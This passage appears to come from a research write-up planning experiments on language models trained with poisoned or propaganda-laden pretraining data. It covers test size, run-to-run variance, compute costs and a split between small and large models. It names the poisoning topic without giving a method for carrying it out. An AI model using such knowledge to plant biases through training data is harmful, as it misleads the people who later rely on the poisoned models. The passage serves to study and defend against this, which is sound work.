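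Giving every model the same items helps, because only the items on which two models disagree affect the measured gap between them. If the models disagreed on 10% of items, a test of about 2,000 items would be enough.

Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points will also score differently, and adding test items doesn't reduce this noise. HateBERT's scores varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs that repeated only the fine-tuning. If scores across full pretraining runs had a standard deviation of about one point, detecting a two-point fall would take around five runs of each version, or twenty in all.

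That is feasible for small models. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* took roughly nine hours on four servers, so twenty runs would take at most about a week and a half on the same equipment. But models of that size are poor at conversation, and most of the persuasion tests described earlier used models with at least 7 billion parameters. A single training run for TildeOpen, which has 30 billion parameters, used 2 trillion tokens and took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

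A sensible plan would be to measure detection in many small models and resistance in a few larger ones. The small models alone couldn't settle even the detection question, because Mohri and colleagues found that quality filters helped small models but hurt larger ones trained for long enough.
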